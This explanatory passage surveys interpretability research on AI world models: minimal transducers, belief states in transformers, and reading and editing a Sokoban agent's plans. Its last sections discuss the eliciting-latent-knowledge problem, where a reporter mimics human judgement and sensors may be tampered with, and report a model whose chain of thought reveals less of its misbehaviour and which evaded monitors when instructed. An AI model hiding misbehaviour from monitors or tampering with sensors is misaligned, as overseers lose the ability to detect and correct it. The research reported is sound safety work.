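The counts are no longer enough once the robot has gone through the whole deck. Moving cards to the bottom preserves their order, so after 13 moves the first card is back on top. A robot that saw red and then black can expect that order again, while one that saw black and then red can expect black first, even though both have counted one card of each colour. Rosas and colleagues' general definition is based on predictions about the whole future, so the two histories need different states. The counts are sufficient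 only if the robot always shuffles before the first card comes round again.

### Why merging may not be enough

In the card example, 1,716 states is the minimum for a simulator that has to work for any behaviour of the robot. But bisimulation doesn't always reach the minimum, because it only merges states that behave identically and can't remove a state whose behaviour is a combination of several others.

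Suppose a robot faces two closed drawers, and a note lists which ones contain a key. The robot opens one drawer. Someone then empties both, refills them at random and writes a new note. The simulator has four states, and the table gives the probability of finding a key in each.

| State | Open the left drawer | Open the right drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Left only | 1 | 0 |
| Right only | 0 | 1 |
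| Both | 1 | 1 |

No two rows are the same, so bisimulation merges nothing. However, the last row equals "left only" plus "right only" minus "neither". The robot can open only one drawer before the refill, so these two columns contain everything it can find out about the current contents. A program could drop the "both" state and represent it with weights of 1 on "left only", 1 on "right only" and −1 on "neither". The weights add up to one, as probabilities should, and give the correct chance of finding a key in each drawer.

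An ordinary transducer can't do this. After the note "both", it must be in a state that is certain to produce a key from either drawer, and no such state is compatible with any other note. So it needs all four states. With ten drawers, an ordinary transducer needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, but a model with negative weights needs only 11.

Rosas and colleagues explain the general case with the formula for a series of outcomes:

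p(y₀, …, yₜ | a₀, …, aₜ) = 1ᵀ T⁽ʸᵗ|ᵃᵗ⁾ … T⁽ʸ⁰|ᵃ⁰⁾ p

The list p contains the probability of starting in each state. Each table T contains the probabilities of producing a particular outcome and moving from one state to another, given a particular action. Multiplying by the row of ones, 1ᵀ, adds up the entries of the result. In an ordinary transducer, none of the numbers in p or T can be negative. A generalised transducer may have negative entries as long as the final probabilities of outcomes are correct.

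Each possible series of actions and outcomes has a list of probabilities, one for each starting state. The number of independent lists is the transducer's canonical dimension, which is 3 in the example with two drawers. If the dimension equals the number of states, no ordinary transducer with fewer states has the same interface. If the dimension is lower, an algorithm can always find a smaller generalised transducer, but Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm that finds the smallest ordinary one.

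The generalised simulator saves space mainly in its tables. With ten drawers, each table shrinks from 1,024 × 1,024 entries to 11 × 11. But the simulator has to carry 11 numbers from step to step, whereas an ordinary one can store its current state as a 10-bit label.

The smaller model is also harder to interpret because it can assign a hidden state a negative value, such as −1, in place of a probability. A probability of 0.3 means that the simulated world is in that state in about 30% of runs, but a negative value can't be read this way. The program can still calculate how likely the robot is to find a key, and use that to generate outcomes. But it can't pick a hidden state at random and record how that state changes, so an engineer can't look up what was in the drawers when something went wrong. Rosas and colleagues conclude that a designer has to trade off efficiency against interpretability.

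### Models made of beliefs

A designer who wants to know what an agent could learn can instead build the model from belief states. Once the action and outcome are known, updating a belief involves no randomness, so an agent could in principle do it as it goes along. The order of the cards, by contrast, is available only to the simulator, not to the robot.

A belief model often has more states than the model it started from, and many of its beliefs may lead to the same predictions. If we merge those, we get what researchers call the ε-transducer. It puts two histories h and h′ in the same state only if

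p(future outcomes | h, future actions) = p(future outcomes | h′, future actions)

for every possible series of future actions and outcomes, of any length.

Rosas and colleagues call a model predictive if its state contains no information about future outcomes beyond what the history provides. They prove that bisimulation reduces every predictive model of an interface to this same ε-transducer, so for these models merging states is always enough and negative weights are unnecessary.

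For the card robot, the ε-transducer has 3,431 states, made up of the 1,716 complete colour patterns and 1,715 incomplete records in which the unseen cards still include both colours. We get the same 3,431 states whether we start from beliefs about 6.2 billion card orders, from beliefs about colour patterns or from the robot's full history. This is the smallest model the robot could compute from its own experience. The simulator's model has about half as many states, 1,716, because it doesn't have to represent the robot's uncertainty.

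The theorem could help researchers compare agents that represent the world differently. Suppose one robot thinks the colours come from a deck of cards, and another thinks they come from a wheel with 13 painted sections that someone repaints at random. If both predict as well as possible, and we merge each robot's beliefs that lead to the same predictions, the two robots' beliefs match one to one. An engineer could also calculate the ε-transducer before examining any agent and use it as a standard for what there is to learn.

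Both robots must have the same interface, though. If one robot's camera can read suits, it can distinguish histories that look the same to the other. They must also predict optimally over the whole future. A robot that keeps only the counts may predict the first pass through the deck perfectly, but it loses distinctions that the ε-transducer keeps. Either robot may also remember more than it needs, such as how often it has shuffled. Nayebi's theorem, about agents that do almost perfectly on the same tests, similarly applies only to memories without unnecessary distinctions.

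### Belief states inside transformers

A transformer that learns to predict a series of symbols has observations but no actions. Without actions, a transducer becomes a hidden Markov model, which produces symbols as it moves between hidden states. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers trained on symbols from hidden Markov models represent beliefs about the hidden states.

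They explain the idea with a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random bit. Suppose an observer starts at an unknown point in the pattern and sees 0 and then 1. The 0 must be the fixed 0, because the random bit is always followed by 0, so a random bit comes next. If the observer instead sees 1 and then 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next symbol has a 50% chance of being 0, but the symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. A network trained to predict one symbol at a time therefore benefits from keeping the two beliefs apart, because the difference affects its predictions one step later.

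The main experiment used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. As an ideal observer reads more symbols, its beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues recorded 64 numbers from the transformer's last layer and fitted a linear probe to convert them into the three probabilities. The recovered points closely resembled the fractal.

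The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when Shai and colleagues fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the correct beliefs among the inputs, the probe placed every point near the centre of the triangle. So the probe did not simply impose the expected shape on the data.

Another process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer of this process can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between these beliefs in the network's activity matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, and the distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. But the probe recovered the beliefs only when it used all the layers together. The last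 layer can drop any distinction that doesn't affect the next symbol.

These results came from probes, so they don't show that the network relies on the beliefs. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, tested this by intervening on the beliefs. They trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents that each receive the other's actions as input. Linear probes recovered separate beliefs about the hidden state of each agent, with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with the belief that a different series of symbols would have produced. This moved the network's prediction about 98% of the way to the correct prediction for the new combination of beliefs. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions. The method did not work for every process they tried.

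A network needs 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 numbers to represent any joint belief about ten components with three hidden states each, but only 10 × 2 = 20 if it can treat the components separately. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that beliefs about two interacting agents stay separate if the agents start out independent and the observer sees everything that passes between them. Less detailed observations can make the beliefs depend on each other. For example, if the observer sees only whether the two agents made the same move, anything it learns about one agent also changes what it should believe about the other.

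According to Ehrlich and colleagues, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) found further evidence of belief geometry in transformers, and Shai and colleagues (2026) found that transformers represent independent processes separately.

### When the agent's habits limit what it meets

The ε-transducer can be infinite even when the environment is very simple. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single hidden bit, which we can picture as a coin under a cup. At each step, a robot can toss the coin again or leave it alone. A sensor then reports heads or tails, and is wrong, say, 10% of the time.

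If the robot tosses the coin and the sensor reports heads, the probability of heads is 0.9. If the robot then leaves the coin alone, a second report of heads raises the probability to 0.988 and a third raises it to 0.9986. Further reports of heads keep raising it, but it never reaches 1. Each of these beliefs gives a slightly different probability for the next report, so a model that covers every possible series of actions needs infinitely many belief states, even though the coin has only two states.

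Now suppose the robot follows a fixed rule. It tosses the coin and then leaves it alone for one step. If the sensor reports heads after that step, the robot leaves the coin for one more step. Then it starts again with a new toss. Under this rule, only five situations matter:

- The robot is about to toss the coin, so its current belief is irrelevant.
- It is about to leave the coin for the first time, and the probability of heads is 0.9 or 0.1.
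- It is about to leave the coin for the second time, and the probability of heads is 0.988 or 0.5.

Baltieri and colleagues add a sixth state for any action the robot would never take in its current situation. The model makes no further predictions after such an action. The infinite model is now finite because the robot never leaves the coin alone long enough to reach the other beliefs. For the same reason, counts are enough for the card robot if it always shuffles in time.

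They also prove that the smallest joint model, which predicts the actions and observations that a particular agent and its environment produce together, always determines the restricted model of the environment. The restricted model has at most one more state than the joint model. In the coin example, the joint model has five states, while a model that only predicts the robot's actions from its observations needs three.

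The restricted model is only useful while the agent keeps acting as it normally does. The six-state model can't predict what would happen if the robot left the coin alone three times in a row. MuZero's learned models had a milder form of this problem, since they were less accurate for actions that the agent was unlikely to choose. An engineer who finds a small set of states in a trained agent therefore still has to establish whether those states describe the environment under any actions or only under the agent's usual behaviour.

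### Applying the theory to trained networks

*AI in a vat* and Baltieri and colleagues' paper contain theorems and worked examples, but no tests on trained networks. The transformer experiments used small artificial processes whose hidden states the researchers had defined, so they could calculate the correct belief for every input and fit a probe to it. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary English text or the images from a robot's camera in a busy office. Beckmann and colleagues' study of the taxi network had the same limit.

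The theory also requires exact predictions, while trained networks only approximate them. The taxi network often represented the same intersection after two different routes, but gave slightly different probabilities to some later turns. The exact definition would put those two histories in different states, which hides what they have in common. A more practical theory would have to tolerate small differences. With a tolerance of one percentage point, for instance, three and four reports of heads in a row would count as the same belief about the coin. Rosas and colleagues leave this to future work and suggest rate-distortion theory as one approach.

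Even an exact ε-transducer specifies only which histories an optimal predictor must distinguish, not where or how a network encodes the distinctions. The network may spread them over several layers, as in the experiment with 36 beliefs, or give them overlapping codes, as in the taxi network.

A network's internal states may not be ordinary probabilities. Baltieri and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Riechers, Elliott and Shai, *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, which argues that networks also use representations outside classical probability theory. If a network used negative weights like those in the drawer example, a linear probe might recover them accurately, but they would not be beliefs about possible states of the world.

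## Reading the plans and beliefs of a Sokoban-playing agent

Researchers decoded belief states from transformers that only had to predict symbols. An agent also chooses actions, so an engineer may want to read its plans as well as its beliefs. The most detailed studies of this use Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

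*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned Sokoban from reward alone. The agent received 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target and 10 for finishing a level, and lost 0.01 for every step. Unlike MuZero, it had no component designed to predict the game or search for moves. It still solved 97.3% of levels it had never seen, and Bush and colleagues cite evidence that agents of this design outperform MuZero at Sokoban.

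### Extra computation before the first move

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the design in 2019. It has three recurrent layers, each with a memory shaped like the board. For an 8 × 8 board, each layer stores 32 numbers at each of 64 positions, or 2,048 numbers in all. A layer updates each position mainly from the numbers at that position and its eight neighbours, but it also uses a summary of the whole grid. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a "tick".

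Information about a distant part of the board can take several ticks to affect the next move. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a corridor that has a box and a target at its far end. Another target lies at the entrance, with a box right next to it. Pushing the nearby box onto its target is the obvious first move, but it blocks the corridor for good. The researchers made the agent stand still for up to five steps before its first move, which gave it three extra ticks per step. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, two steps of waiting at 10 squares, and three at 14.

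The agent had an incentive not to choose to wait, because in training each step of delay made later rewards count for 3% less. A five-step delay therefore reduced the value of all later rewards by 14%. But the agent loses more if it ruins a level by starting too early. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that their network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level to gain time, and that training encouraged this.

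### Arrows on the board

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent plans in terms of squares. For each square, they asked in which direction a box will next leave it, and from which direction the agent will next step onto it. The answer to each question is one of the four directions or "never". They recorded 3,000 games, labelled every square with what later happened there, and trained linear probes to predict the labels. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers at the square itself.

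Most squares are labelled "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high for an answer only if the probe finds most cases of it and is usually right when it gives that answer. The table shows the average F1 score over the five answers. A probe that always answered "never" would score less than 0.2.

| What the probe predicts | Squares it reads | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
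|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push | 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Direction of the next push | 3 × 3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Direction of the agent's next step | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Direction of the agent's next step | 3 × 3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

A probe that reads one square of the raw board predictably scores low, because the square shows only whether it contains a wall, a box or something else. Scores for the raw board roughly double when the probe can read nine squares, but scores for the agent's memory rise much less. So the agent keeps most of its plan for a square at the matching position in its memory.

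The probes also ruled out the possibility that the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes that read a whole layer predicted the move one to ten steps ahead only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The plan is more like arrows on a map, which show where each box will go but not when.

### How the plan forms

While the agent stood still for five steps, Bush and colleagues decoded its plan after each of the 15 ticks. On average over 1,000 games, later plans predicted the agent's subsequent behaviour better than earlier ones. Pictures of the decoded arrows show paths growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the agent first planned to push two boxes to the same target. One of them could reach only that target, and within a few ticks the agent planned to push the other box elsewhere.

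When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent found another. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it sometimes kept to the longer one. It even formed plans after they removed it from the board, though it later lost some of these plans for reasons nobody has explained. These are selected examples from levels designed to make plans easy to see, so we can't infer from them how often each kind of revision happens. The corridor tests are stronger evidence of search, because the agent needed more time when it had further to look.

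### Editing the plan

Bush and colleagues edited the plan much as others edited the taxi network's position, by adding a direction to the agent's memory. To put a "left" arrow on a square, for example, they added the probe's 32 weights for "left" to the 32 numbers in memory for that square. They edited the plan in 400 levels that each had a short solution and a longer one. The two routes were for the agent itself in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. They marked the squares of the short route as "never" and put an arrow at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

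For the agent's own path, the edits worked in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Random changes of similar size worked in 28% to 34%, so disturbing the memory along the short route is sometimes enough. For the path of a box, the edits worked in 56% of cases in layer 1, 73% in layer 2 and 81% in layer 3, while random changes worked in 32%, 31% and 4%.

Edits could also improve the agent's play. By default it solved none of a second set of 200 corridor levels, but with the right arrows in its memory it could solve some without waiting. A random disturbance is more likely to spoil a solution than to solve a puzzle, so these improvements are better evidence that the agent uses the arrows.

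The best layer to read was not always the best to edit. The smallest probes read box pushes most accurately from layer 2. But in the corridor levels, adding an arrow in layer 2 to make the agent push the nearby box aside worked no better than a random change. An engineer who wants to stop a plan therefore can't assume that editing the most readable layer will work.

### From the plan to the rules behind it

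In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plans of a similar network, trained on 10 × 10 boards, without using probes. They looked at each of the 32 numbers per position separately. The values of one such number over the whole grid form a picture of the board, which they call a channel. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 hold parts of the plan. One, for example, is high on squares from which a box will move right. The researchers could not interpret 21 others.

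Erasing what the 59 channels carried over from earlier computation reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to a random 37 of them reduced it by 41.3%, and to the 37 channels outside the plan, by 10.5%.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compared how often edits to these channels and edits based on probes could change the agent's move. Edits to the agent-movement channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probes. They conclude that probes also pick up channels that correlate with the plan but do not cause it. For box movements, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference barely larger than the margin of error. Edits to the channels for the next move worked almost every time, but these channels come just before the output, so their success is little evidence about planning.

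The weights between channels show how a plan grows. If the "right" channel is high at one square, the weights raise it at the next square to the right, where a box would be after the push. Other weights extend the path backward from the target. If a box is six pushes from its target and each end of the path grows by one square per tick, the two ends meet after three ticks instead of six. Walls add negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it, so another path can replace it. If two directions compete at the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

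These weights encode where a move leads, so they are part of a transition function. They are stored facts about the game and stay the same in every level, unlike the arrows, which are intended actions and change as the agent plays. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which enabled the agent to solve a level of 40 × 40 squares.

From the weights, the researchers also concluded that the agent does not compare the lengths of routes, although it usually takes the shorter of two. They found no record of length in the plan. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet first as the plan forms, and the researchers could use this to make it take the longer one.

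### What made the plan readable

Sokoban's rules and board are fully known, and a recording of a game supplies the correct label for every square. The researchers had a good idea of what to look for, and they knew where to look for each arrow because the network's memory has the same shape as the board. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the representations were local and linear, and that the assumption of locality probably fails for many other networks.

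The arrows are not unique to one network design. Bush and colleagues found similar ones in a network of 24 blocks without recurrence, though this network also kept the shape of the board. Its plan for the boxes improved up to about the tenth block, and its plan for the agent's own steps improved up to about the sixteenth.

In a small version of Pac-Man, the researchers found little evidence that the same kind of agent represented the labels that had worked in Sokoban. Probes did better when the labels covered only the next 16 steps, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the agent stored the directions of its steps or just the squares. The agent often seemed to be heading for a particular pill or ghost, so they suspect that their labels only correlate with its real plan.

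A general agent, such as a robot in an office or a language model with access to the internet, usually has none of these advantages. Engineers can still label its intended actions by recording what it does next, but they can't label its beliefs this way. Sokoban avoids this problem because the agent always sees the whole board, so there are no hidden facts for it to be right or wrong about.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

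To train a probe to read an agent's belief about something nobody can observe directly, someone must first judge what is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how that judgment can fail. In its example, a network predicts what cameras will record, and a planner looks for actions whose predicted recordings look good to people. Some of those actions may tamper with the cameras, and the network may contain information about the tampering that the recordings do not show. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train the network to report such facts.

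Suppose the camera watches a diamond in a vault. People train a second network, the reporter, to read the first network's activity and answer whether the diamond is still there. They write the training answers themselves, for simple situations they can judge. One possible reporter translates what the first network holds, while another works out what a person would conclude from the recording. If people judge all the training cases correctly, both reporters get a perfect score.

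If a thief hangs a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator of human judgement reports that it is there. More training examples help only with tricks that people can see through. If people mislabel even one example, training favours the wrong reporter, because the simulator matches their answer and the translator doesn't.

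The Alignment Research Center, which published the problem, held a competition for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the first network's internal state, because a simulator needs only the recording. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. If a person would think the diamond is 90% likely to be there, this reporter answers "gone" in 10% of such cases, whether or not the diamond is there. Its answers depend on the internal state but reveal nothing about what the state represents.

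A large model trained on human writing may already encode what people would conclude, and a probe trained on human answers could find that encoding instead of the model's own belief. This could happen even with a small linear probe, which has little room to simulate a person itself. An intervention may not show which of the two the probe found, since a model can use its prediction of what people think when it chooses its output.

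*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In Sokoban, the shared grid provided most of that mapping. The studies of the taxi network and of belief states in transformers avoid the difficulty because the researchers already knew the right answers. Recovering a model from an agent's choices needs no trained reporter, but it requires goals that refer to states people can already specify.

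### Written reasoning in large language models

Many large language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A person or another program can monitor this text without access to the network's activity. The text may mention some of the model's stored facts, current beliefs and intended actions, but like an agent's notes, it may omit what determines the next action.

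The chain of thought has recently become a less informative source. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's September 2026 system card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability compared with earlier models. According to the card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, this means that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. A monitor can therefore miss a harmful plan even if it understands every sentence in the chain of thought.

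Astra is harder to monitor, but according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, it is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The evidence that it could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That limit may not be very reassuring, since Astra did almost as well on the ARC-AGI-3 games with its reasoning setting at "none".

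Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing the next token. The Sokoban network's ticks are similar, and its plan could change completely while the agent stood still. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until no one can read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.
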